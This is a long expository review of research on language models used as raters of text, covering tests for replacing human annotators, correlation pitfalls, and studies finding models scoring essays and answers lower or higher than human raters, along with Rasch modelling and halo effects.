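Suppose three people score an explanation 4, 5 and 6, and the model gives it a 5. If we set aside the third person's score, the model's error against the other two is √[(1 + 0) / 2] = 0.71. The third person's error is √[(4 + 1) / 2] = 1.58, so the model is closer. It is also closer than the person who gave a 4, and it ties with the person who gave a 5. If the model had given a 3, it would have tied with the third person and been further off than the other two. Unlike correlation, this test penalizes a model for scoring too low.

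The margin can determine whether a model passes. For example, a model might be closer than one person on 43 of 100 texts, less close on 42, and tied on 15. Counting ties for both, the advantage probabilities are 0.58 for the model and 0.57 for the person. With no margin, the model fails against this person because a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. With a margin of 0.2, the *p*-value before correction is about 0.01, and the model would probably succeed. A model that passes is therefore good enough given its lower cost, but not necessarily better than a person.

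Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one of the 24 combinations passed on nine of the datasets. A model could therefore often replace human annotators, but a researcher who tries 24 combinations and keeps the best has a better chance of a pass than one who tests a single model.

The test requires the same people to rate every text, which many studies can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts that each have several human scores, replaces one score per text with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human scores have an alpha of 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, and alpha must reliably stay above 0.56 after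 the replacement.

By that standard, GPT-3.5 would have failed in the ACORN study of commonsense explanations, where replacing one of the five human raters with it increased disagreement by 13%. Replacing a rater with GPT-4o reduced disagreement slightly.

Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of them (35%). Choosing the best of five prompting techniques for each model raised this to 95 (47%). The results depended mainly on the task. Models that passed with 300 texts often passed with about 100 too.

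Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human raters have an alpha of at least 0.2, because otherwise there is little shared judgment for a model to match. The crowd workers whom Huang and colleagues rejected had an alpha of 0.139, too low for the test. A model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, since the test compares it with a typical member of the whole group.

### How disagreement can hide a model's mistakes

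When people agree about some texts and disagree about others, an average agreement rate can hide a model's errors on the texts they agree about. Suppose that people judge 100 answers as good or bad. Twenty are clear enough that everyone agrees, and the other 80 are so ambiguous that each person in effect chooses at random. Two people will agree on about 60 answers (all 20 clear ones and half of the rest). A model that judges only 16 of the clear answers correctly will agree with a person on about 56, which is close to the human rate even though the model gets a fifth of the clear cases wrong.

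Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, warn that an overall correlation can conceal a model's errors. They recommend grouping items by how uncertain the human ratings are and examining each group separately. If a model does worse than people mainly on items where human raters largely agree, disagreement among the raters can't explain its errors.

This method can set the human standard too high. If researchers define the clear items as those on which their raters agreed, those raters will necessarily agree well on them, and some of that agreement will have been luck. Researchers can avoid this by having one group of people select the clear items and another set the standard.

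### Single texts and whole systems

An item-level correlation compares the model's scores with human scores for individual texts. A system-level correlation first averages the scores for each AI system's texts and then compares the averages. Researchers need the item-level figure to grade essays or filter out bad answers, and the system-level figure to rank AI systems.

The same rater can do very differently on the two. Suppose that the systems' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the quality of each system's texts varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's random errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the human scores contain no error, the item-level correlation is

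√[(0.09 + 0.25) / (0.09 + 0.25 + 1)] = 0.50

Averaging 100 texts per system reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.01 and brings the system-level correlation to about 0.95, but it doesn't make the model any better at judging a single text.

System-level correlations have a different weakness: most studies compare only a few systems. Han, Shin and colleagues compared five systems, each of which wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and its ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking (*p* = 0.28). Of the 120 possible ways to order five systems, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.60 with the human order, so a random order would do at least this well more than one time in six.

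Han and colleagues describe the correlation as moderate and suggest using LLM raters to eliminate weak systems. The LLM and the human raters agreed on the two worst of the five systems, but two systems picked at random would match the human choice one time in ten. One of the two was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sentences often broke off in the middle, so recognizing it as weak took little judgment. Five systems are too few to support the advice, though it may still be sensible.

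A high system-level correlation can be misleading. Coherence had the highest system-level correlation with overall human quality, at 0.67, but the model gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 texts that people had rated, so its scores showed almost nothing about which texts were better. The average scores for four of the five systems differed by at most 0.006 points on a 1–5 scale, and most of the system ranking depended on those differences.

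Some of its other scores were far from the human ones. When an interviewer exclaimed that something was "a lot", one system wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the model gave it 2 for faithfulness because the excerpt did not explicitly mention astonishment. Another interpretation got 2.22 from people and 5 from the model. Averages over many texts can hide such errors, which matter to anyone who uses individual scores.

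### The range of results across tasks

Averaging over tasks can be just as misleading. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score work people had made with the help of chatbots: images copying a target, messages applying for a sales job, and funny phrases to fit sets of initials. To check the scores, three people rated 54 submissions for each task. The table's last two columns are estimates from the formulas above, which are only approximate for Spearman correlations.

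| Task | Average between two people | GPT-5 with mean of three people | Fourth person with that mean | Perfect model with that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.301 across the tasks, compared with 0.298 for pairs of human raters, so Morabito and colleagues conclude that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. A fourth human rater's correlation would probably have averaged about 0.40. GPT-5 seems to have done better than a person on images and worse on the two writing tasks, though the margin of error is wide with 54 submissions per task. Its correlations on the writing tasks were not clearly different from zero.

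Morabito and colleagues also argue that a model can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. Their image results contradict this, since the model's agreement with people (0.575) was well above people's agreement with each other (0.387). The ceiling for agreement with the mean of three people was about 0.81 for images and 0.68 for the funny phrases, so human disagreement explains only part of the low scores for writing.

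JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of datasets from Bavaresco and colleagues, shows how much one model's results can vary, although the models they tested in 2024 are now old. GPT-4o had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded tasks, but its correlations on individual datasets ranged from 0.17 for a set of Chinese-to-English translations to 0.82 for explanations of how to solve maths problems. On the news summaries from Fabbri and colleagues' SummEval, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and the open model Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.54. On another set of news summaries, GPT-4o was ahead, with 0.59 to Mixtral's 0.44. Every model agreed with people more on human-written text than on AI-generated text, which is a concern because developers mostly use LLM raters on AI-generated text.

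Results for essays vary even more. Among the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 and quadratic weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Many of the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.80. In one study, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 across models, and in another, kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, prompts and datasets. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, partly because some studies reported only their best result and others reported all their results. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the lowest figures are weak evidence of how current models perform.

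Newer models can still correlate poorly with human raters on expert work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 51 lawyers on answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers and GPT-5.4 scored the answers against detailed rubrics for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others. The average Spearman correlation between the lawyers' and GPT-5.4's orderings was 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with pairwise comparisons.

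With three levels to order and no ties, the correlation for a single task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If GPT-5.4 had ordered the levels at random, the average over 30 tasks would have had a standard error of about 0.13. The rubric result is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the pairwise comparison result is clearly better than chance.

The low rubric result may be mostly due to the human reference. When the lawyers used rubrics, their orderings had an average correlation of only 0.150 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.908 when they compared answers in pairs. A model can't agree closely with an ordering that is mostly noise. The pairwise reference was much more consistent, so GPT-5.4's 0.375 there is better evidence of a real shortcoming. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611. The better answers also tended to be longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate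 that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. Some of the agreement between lawyers and models could therefore reflect a shared preference for longer answers.

Many of the essay-scoring studies that Li and colleagues reviewed fell short of the usual benchmark, a weighted kappa of 0.70. A fixed threshold can reject a model that agrees with noisy reference scores as well as a trained person would, and it can accept a model that does much worse than people on an easy task. Readers could tell these cases apart if studies also reported how well another trained rater agrees with the same reference scores.

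## Do language models score lower than human raters?

Language models usually give English school essays much lower scores than human raters do. The evidence from other material is mixed, and in several studies the models gave higher scores than people did. The studies use different scales, so their offsets (model score minus human score) are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's range. An offset of −0.5 on a 1–6 scale, which has a range of 5, is −10%.

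### School essays

Huang and colleagues inferred under-scoring from scatter plots, but Kundu and Barbosa published the average marks. They used 1,783 essays on the usefulness of computers from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a collection of school essays that the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012. On a scale of 1 to 6, two human raters gave average marks of 4.26 and 4.27, Llama 2 averaged 3.62, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, averaged 1.90. Llama 2 scored 0.64 points lower than the first rater (13% of the range) and ChatGPT 2.36 points lower (47%), and both gaps are too large to be explained by chance with this many essays.

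The gap was also large on 1,569 stories about patience, which raters marked from 0 to 15. The human averages were 8.02 and 8.04, compared with 2.66 for Llama and 2.07 for ChatGPT. These figures are weaker evidence that the models mark severely, because the models seem to have had trouble with the marking scheme, which adds up scores for four traits and counts one of them twice. ChatGPT gave trait scores outside the permitted range for 19 stories and Llama did so for 16, and Llama's highest total was 26, above the maximum of 15.

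The size of the offset also depends on which human raters the model is compared with. For a later dataset, ASAP++, one annotator scored each of the computer essays from 1 to 6 on five traits, such as organization and word choice. According to Kundu and Barbosa's figures, these scores were on average 0.56 standard deviations below the original raters' marks. Llama's scores were only 0.16 standard deviations below the annotator's, while ChatGPT's were 2.35 below. The comparison is rough because trait scores and an overall mark measure somewhat different things.

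Both of those models date from 2023. In August 2026, Sunkavalli reported results for 12 newer models from four developers. The models marked 2,377 essays (977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English) three times each. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick an analysis that suits the results. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because it became unavailable during the study. The English figures are averages over four essay tasks with different scales.

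| Model | Portuguese offset (0–1,000 scale) | Portuguese *r* | English offset (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17 |
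| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored the Portuguese essays lower than people did, and all twelve together averaged 88 points lower, or about 9% of the range. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with human scores but marked 147 points lower than people on average. Newer versions were not consistently harsher or more lenient than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

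The human marks for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference, however. Students wrote the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and submitted them to websites that correct essays. The collection has one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them or how many people were involved, so nobody can check whether the websites marked generously. If their marks were 60 points too high, five of the twelve models would be lenient instead of one. The 219-point difference between the harshest and most lenient models doesn't depend on the human marks, so it is more trustworthy than any single model's offset from them.

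The English essays, also from ASAP, have a much better reference. Two trained raters marked each essay independently, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range on each task. The 11 models averaged between 12% and 31% below the raters, and every model scored lower than the raters on average on every task.

The gap varied with the task as well as the model. On average, the models scored 31% below the raters on the patience stories, 24% below on the computer essays, 14% below on another set of argumentative essays and 8% below on a set of long stories. The newer Llama models scored about 26% below the raters on the computer essays, twice as far below as Llama 2 in Kundu and Barbosa's study, though the prompts were different.

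The two studies share a collection of essays, so they are not fully independent. ASAP's raters agree closely with one another, but other qualified people might mark at a different level, and the ASAP++ annotator seems to have marked lower. Much of the evidence for very large offsets therefore depends on how strictly one group of raters marked.

Sunkavalli's figures for individual models also depend on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall mark on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones moved one model's marks by 0.79 standard deviations, or about 140 points. Setting the temperature to zero changed no model's average by more than 9 points.

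### Dialogue and written answers

Rao and Callison-Burch found under-scoring on a wider range of material. They used seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales: essays by learners of English, single chatbot turns, whole conversations, replies from AI assistants, long answers to questions from Reddit, and two sets of conversational replies. Three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) rated the texts, as did Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text.

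All three LLMs and Jev gave lower average scores than people did on six of the seven sets. The exception was one of the two sets of conversational replies. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a second way of questioning Jev, and with those results included, 31 of the 35 average scores were lower than people's. They then repeated the LLM ratings with more reasoning, with the whole rubric in one prompt, and with more expensive models from the same developers. Each time, the LLMs and Jev all gave lower average scores than people on six of the seven sets.

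On every dataset, the three LLMs agreed with one another more closely than with the human ratings, and they often gave the same wrong score. Finding the same offset in all three is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in three unrelated raters. Rao and Callison-Burch also wrote their own rubrics for the models, while the human raters had used each dataset's original instructions.

A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, scored lower than people on four sets and higher on three, so it did not show the same pattern. One of those three was the set of assistant replies. The Decider's training data included human scores from the same source, so it may have learned something about how people rated that material.

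Even the Decider's low scoring on the learner essays depends on the rounding rule, because many of the mean human ratings there fall halfway between two levels. The Decider's offset is −0.46 levels if halves round up, as in the main analysis, and +0.004 if they round down. Against the unrounded means, which are the fairest reference, the offset is −0.23.

The same rounding also makes the other models look 0.23 levels harsher on these essays than they were. It probably doesn't explain their whole offset, which was larger here than on any other set. After rounding, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of those from any LLM or from Jev.

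Two studies described earlier also found that language models scored lower than people on 1–5 scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored business advice roughly one point lower than managers did, while the average gap for explanations of film recommendations was only 0.11 points.

### Studies in which models were generous

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon et al., 2026) reports a large difference in the opposite direction. In a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap, 388 employees used Microsoft's Copilot to write workplace documents. Pairs of employees wrote plans for adopting AI, and individuals wrote responses to concerns about it, such as data privacy and job losses. GPT-4o-mini scored all the documents. Eight trained people scored a sample without seeing the model's scores, and 61 documents in the sample received two human scores.

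GPT-4o-mini gave the plans an average of 13.8 on a scale from 2 to 22, compared with 9.6 from people. For the responses, on a scale from 4 to 20, the averages were 17.3 and 11.8. These offsets are +21% and +34% of the range, about as large as the negative ones on ASAP essays. The model gave full marks to 68% of the responses. The larger GPT-4o scored only 0.34 points lower than GPT-4o-mini on average in a sample of 176 documents.

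The model still ranked documents fairly well, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 for the plans and 0.58 for the responses. Farach and colleagues also report weighted kappas of −0.40 and −0.21 between the model and the two human raters. An offset can't explain those negative values, because with the usual quadratic weights, kappa falls below zero only if one rater's scores tend to go down as the other's go up. The rank correlations are positive, so the kappas are probably wrong or defined unusually, and the averages are much better evidence of leniency.

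The human scores were not very consistent either, with a weighted kappa of only 0.21 between raters. Another group of eight raters might have produced a different offset, but a gap of a fifth to a third of the range would probably remain.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models graded more leniently than native speakers. The native speakers scored 302 AI-written answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Answers earned points for correct content and lost points for errors, so scores could be negative. When asked for the Iraqi nicknames of two banknotes, one AI system missed everything required and made six errors, so its answer scored −26 out of 37 points (−70%).

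The five models then scored the answers with the same criteria. These were their offsets in percentage points:

| Model | Offset | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

The offsets for GPT-5.4 and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the standard errors are about 0.7 and 1.1 points. The other three models clearly gave higher scores than the human graders.

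Part of that generosity comes from the study's design. The human grader listed the errors in each answer, and the models checked only those errors. A model could overlook a listed error and give too high a score, but it could not take off points for an error the grader had missed. Models could be harsh only by refusing credit for correct content. Each answer also had only one human grader, and Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones.

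The national exam study more closely resembles the essay studies above. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used essays from Estonia's 2024 trial exams, 781 from 9th grade and 764 from 12th grade. Two human assessors had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total of 0 to 27. The models marked each criterion in a separate call.

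In 9th grade, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.66 points below the human average (the paper's text misprints the difference as −0.36), and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 points below it. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the human average, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 points above it and GPT-4.1 scored 1.71 points above it. In 12th grade, Karjus and colleagues tested only two of these models. Both scored above the human average, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 1.73 points and GPT-4.1 by 4.68.

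Gemini 2.0 Flash thus went from harsh to lenient between the two grades. Adding the offsets to the human averages shows how that happened.

| Rater | 9th-grade average | 12th-grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 16.08 | 13.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.97 | 15.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.79 | 18.60 |

The models gave the older students slightly higher marks than the younger ones, while people gave them marks about two points lower, probably because the exam expects more of older students. Most of the change in the offset therefore came from the human marks. When Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 stronger instructions against leniency for the 12th-grade essays, its offset fell only from 4.68 to 4.27.

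LLM raters can also be too generous when grading answers to factual questions. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM raters in three languages. They first checked each model's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a correct answer and where it appeared. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) summarizes their finding as follows: LLM raters tend to give wrong answers too much credit when no reference answer is available.

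This finding contradicts the idea that LLM raters are always harsh. But it is about correctness, so it is weak evidence of how a model would score a text's clarity. A model that accepts wrong answers also won't necessarily score higher than human raters on average, since it could reject just as many right ones.

Girrbach and colleagues also describe LLM raters as generous when they have no reference answer, because twelve models gave chatbot responses scores that clustered near the top of the scale. Their data show which response in each pair is better but include no human scores on the same scale. People might have scored most of those responses highly too, so the clustering is not evidence that the models score higher than people do.

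### What separates harsh results from generous ones?

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's Claude models were among the harshest on Sunkavalli's essays, but Claude Opus 4.7 was the second most generous of five models on the Arabic answers. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model in Portuguese, but its scores in English were 19% of the scoring range lower than the human raters'. Whether a person or an AI wrote the text doesn't seem to matter much either. Models under-scored AI assistants' replies in one study and over-scored AI-written Arabic answers in another. They also under-scored student essays in ASAP but sometimes over-scored those in Estonia.

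When questions have a right answer, scores depend heavily on the marking instructions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that scores for exam answers were inflated and differed more between models when the models had no rubric. With a rubric built around the official answers, the choice of model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, where the rubric left much more to judgment, differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7%.

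A reference answer can also make a model too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect, as did human raters with access to the official answers. The LLM wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it passed 62.1%, compared with 72.0% for the human raters. It often rejected answers that were accurate but less specific than it required. Its verdicts still correlated with the human ones at about 0.76.

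Missing reference answers might therefore explain some generous scores on factual questions, but not the essay results, because school essays have no single correct answer and models still marked many of them harshly.

The wording of the prompt alone can change whether a model scores too low or too high. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer-science exams, Gemma 3 27B marked on average 1.52 points too low with a neutral prompt, 11.50 too low with a strict one and 2.29 too high with a lenient one. GLM-4 32B marked on average 0.50 points too high with the neutral prompt, 9.43 too low with the strict one and 5.00 too high with the lenient one.

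The harsher prompt in Estonia had far less effect, so the effect of asking for strictness varies. Some of the difference between the Estonian and ASAP results could still come from the prompts. Karjus and colleagues reminded the models that they were reading "just a text by an Estonian 9th grader" and had them explain their reasoning before scoring. Sunkavalli asked for scores in a fixed format and allowed too little space for an explanation first. None of these studies tried both prompts on the same essays.

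Human standards vary at least as much. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave it a 1 because it didn't cite the decisive section of the law. Three models scored the same answer between 5.5 and 6, which was far more lenient than the first examiner and harsher than the other two, but within a point of the three examiners' average.

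Whether models score lower than people may also depend on where the human average falls on the scale. Models scored lower on the ASAP computer essays, where the human average was about 65% of the way up the scale, and on the managers' business advice, where it was close to 90%. They scored higher for Estonian 12th-graders, where it was about 52%, and for the documents at Gap, where it was between 38% and 49%. Models that stay near the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. But only a few studies show it, and the patience stories don't fit, because models scored them far below a human average that was only slightly above the middle.

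Comparisons between these studies can only suggest explanations, because the models, prompts, material and human raters all differ at once. Sunkavalli's study used the same 11 models to mark both the Portuguese and the English essays. Even after adjusting for differences in human marking, the severity of five models changed notably between the two collections. The cause is unclear because the language, rubric and human raters also differed, but the result shows that an offset measured on one set of essays may not apply to another.

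The studies also differ in how reliably they measure the average human score. ASAP and the Estonian exams have two trained raters per essay and hundreds of essays, which makes their averages precise. The Gap averages come from only 61 documents, and the Arabic and Portuguese reference scores have no second human score to check them against. In the table below, percentages in brackets are shares of the scale's range.

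| Study | Model | Material | Scale | Correlation | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and Barbosa | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Computer essays | 1–6 | *r* = 0.23 | −2.36 (−47%) |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Llama 2 | Computer essays | 1–6 | *r* = 0.59 | −0.64 (−13%) |
| Kundu and Barbosa | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Patience stories | 0–15 | *r* = 0.18 | −6.0 (−40%) |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Llama 2 | Patience stories | 0–15 | *r* = 0.38 | −5.4 (−36%) |
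| Sunkavalli | 12 models | Portuguese essays | 0–1,000 | *r* = 0.47 to 0.56 | −189 to +30 (−19% to +3%) |
| Sunkavalli | 11 models | English essays | Four scales | *r* = 0.51 to 0.69 for the best models | −31% to −12% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Three LLMs and Jev | Essays, dialogue, answers | Ordered levels | Weighted kappa 0.18 to 0.53 | Negative on six of seven sets |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Decider | Learner essays | 1–5 | – | −0.46 to 0.00, depending on rounding |
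| *Beyond Case Law* | One LLM | Legal answers | Correct or incorrect | *r* = 0.76 | −9.9 percentage points |
| Karjus and colleagues | Five models | 9th-grade essays | 0–27 | – | −3.66 to +1.71 (−14% to +6%) |
| Karjus and colleagues | Two models | 12th-grade essays | 0–27 | – | +1.73 to +4.68 (+6% to +17%) |
| Abdoli and colleagues | Five models | Answers about Arabic | Percentage of points | – | −1.1 to +6.6 percentage points |
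| Farach and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Workplace plans | 2–22 | rho = 0.79 | +4.2 (+21%) |
| Farach and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Workplace responses | 4–20 | rho = 0.58 | +5.5 (+34%) |

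## Does the gap differ between dimensions and between weak and strong work?

The gap between model and human scores varies with the dimension being scored and the quality of the work, which an overall average does not show. In one study, a model scored learners' essays lower than people did on a five-level scale, by 1.71 levels for grammar but only 0.26 for cohesion. Models often score strong work too low and weak work too high, although random error in the human scores exaggerates this pattern.

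### Separating the rater from the dimension

A low score for clarity can come from an unclear text, a harsh rater, a dimension on which everyone gives low scores, or a scale whose upper levels are hard to reach. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, estimates these four influences together:

ln[*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)] = θ(text) − ρ(rater) − δ(dimension) − τ(*c*)

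*P*(*c*) is the probability that a rater gives a text the score *c* on some dimension, and *P*(*c* + 1) is the probability of the next higher score. The right side contains the text's quality (θ), the rater's severity (ρ), the dimension's difficulty (δ) and the threshold between the two scores (τ). All four are in logits, a unit of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score over the lower one by about 2.7.

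Suppose a 1–5 scale has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the dimension has a difficulty of 0. A rater with a severity of 0 gives an ordinary text of quality 1 an average score of 3.87, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 3.00. For an excellent text of quality 3, the averages are 4.79 and 4.48. The same increase in severity lowers the ordinary text's average by 0.87 points and the excellent text's by only 0.31, because the scale's limits compress scores near its ends.

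Severity is measured relative to a zero point. Sunkavalli set the severity of the human scores to zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's severity of 2.34 logits means it was that much harsher than people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the statistical model twice, once to eight people's ratings of the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval and once to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open language models. Each fit has its own zero, so we cannot tell from the results whether the language models were harsher than people on any dimension.

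Cong and colleagues show where the ratings were hardest to predict. For each summary and dimension, they averaged the absolute differences between the actual ratings and those predicted by the fitted Rasch model. They counted a case as hard if this average was above the median for its group of raters.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
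| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that models struggle to rate consistency because it requires checking facts against the article, while people apply more varied standards to coherence. The gap on consistency was still 26 percentage points when they compared only the three experts with the seven largest models.

Another possible explanation is that this version of the Rasch model gives each summary a single quality level for all four dimensions. If a fluent summary contains a false claim, raters who notice it will give a high score for fluency and a low one for consistency. Both scores will be far from the Rasch model's predictions, even if every rater agrees on them. So some of the cases that count as hard may be ones in which the language models correctly distinguished the dimensions.

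### Offsets on single dimensions

Rao and Callison-Burch directly compare LLM and human score levels. They had three LLMs score 258 essays by learners of English on six traits, with a separate call for each trait. The table shows how far the LLMs' scores were above or below the unrounded mean of two trained raters, in levels on a 1–5 scale.

| Trait | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
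|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Syntax | −0.91 | −0.53 | −0.83 |
| Vocabulary | −0.99 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| Phraseology | −1.16 | −0.56 | −1.12 |
| Conventions | −1.22 | −0.46 | −0.99 |
| Grammar | −1.71 | −0.76 | −1.35 |

All three models were harshest on grammar and most lenient on cohesion. The essays were the same for every trait, so the difference must come from how people and models apply the scale for each trait.

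Under-scoring was also uneven across the other texts in the study. Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings per text for 31 dimensions, including the six above. On average, the three LLMs and the classifier Jev scored within 0.3 levels of the human ratings on 15 of these dimensions and more than half a level too low on at least 11.

Those 11 include how informative a chatbot was over a whole conversation. The models were too generous on a yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, which is closer to clarity. People judged 23 of 72 replies not understandable, and no model recognized more than 35% of these. This fits Huang and colleagues' impression that ChatGPT was harshest on informativeness. The ratings of film recommendations conflict with that impression, since models were lenient about whether an explanation helped the reader understand.

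The offset can differ between datasets even when the dimension is the same. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same definition of "engaging" for two sets of chatbot replies, both rated on a three-level scale. Jev and the LLMs rated the first set 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low, but the second at most 0.31 levels too low. The human raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings on the first set and 34.7% on the second.

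A study of more advanced writers found nearly the opposite order of traits. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students whose first language was not English. Language teachers and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B) scored the reviews from 1 to 10 on nine criteria. The researchers questioned each model in three ways, giving nine model averages per criterion. The table shows the lowest and highest of these averages for six of the criteria.

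| Criterion | Three human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 6.7 to 7.8 | 6.3 to 7.5 |
| Content and clarity of ideas | 7.1 to 7.8 | 5.7 to 7.1 |
| Flow of ideas | 7.1 to 7.9 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| Use of connectors | 7.2 to 8.1 | 4.5 to 6.0 |
| Grammar and sentence structure | 7.2 to 7.7 | 5.7 to 7.8 |
| Academic vocabulary | 7.0 to 8.2 | 6.1 to 7.2 |

Connectors are words such as "because" and "however" that link sentences. The highest model average for connectors was more than a point below the lowest human average. Weighted kappa for this criterion was at most 0.09 between a person and a model, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 between two people and 0.28 to 0.55 between two models that received the questions in the same way. The models' lower scores alone reduce kappa, so part of this disagreement is about how high to score overall rather than which essays use connectors well.

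In the learners' essays, the gap was smallest for cohesion, which includes the use of connectors, and largest for grammar. In the graduate students' writing, connectors had the largest gap and grammar had one of the smaller ones. The cause is unclear because the studies used different models, scales and writers. A correction for one dimension in one study may therefore be wrong for the same dimension in another.

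### Halo

Halo is the tendency to let one overall impression influence every score. Suppose an explanation deserves 6 for informativeness and 3 for clarity, but a rater's overall impression pulls these to 5 and 4. The average is still 4.5, so the overall offset is zero, but informativeness is now a point too low and clarity a point too high. A writer who reads these scores would underestimate how much more work the clarity needs than the informativeness.

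Halo makes separate dimensions less informative because their errors no longer cancel. If the errors in *k* scores correlate with one another at *r*, averaging the scores removes only as much error as averaging this many independent scores:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Five scores with a correlation of 0.15 between them are equivalent to 3.1 independent scores. At a correlation of 0.49, they are equivalent to only 1.7, so most of the benefit of scoring five dimensions is lost.

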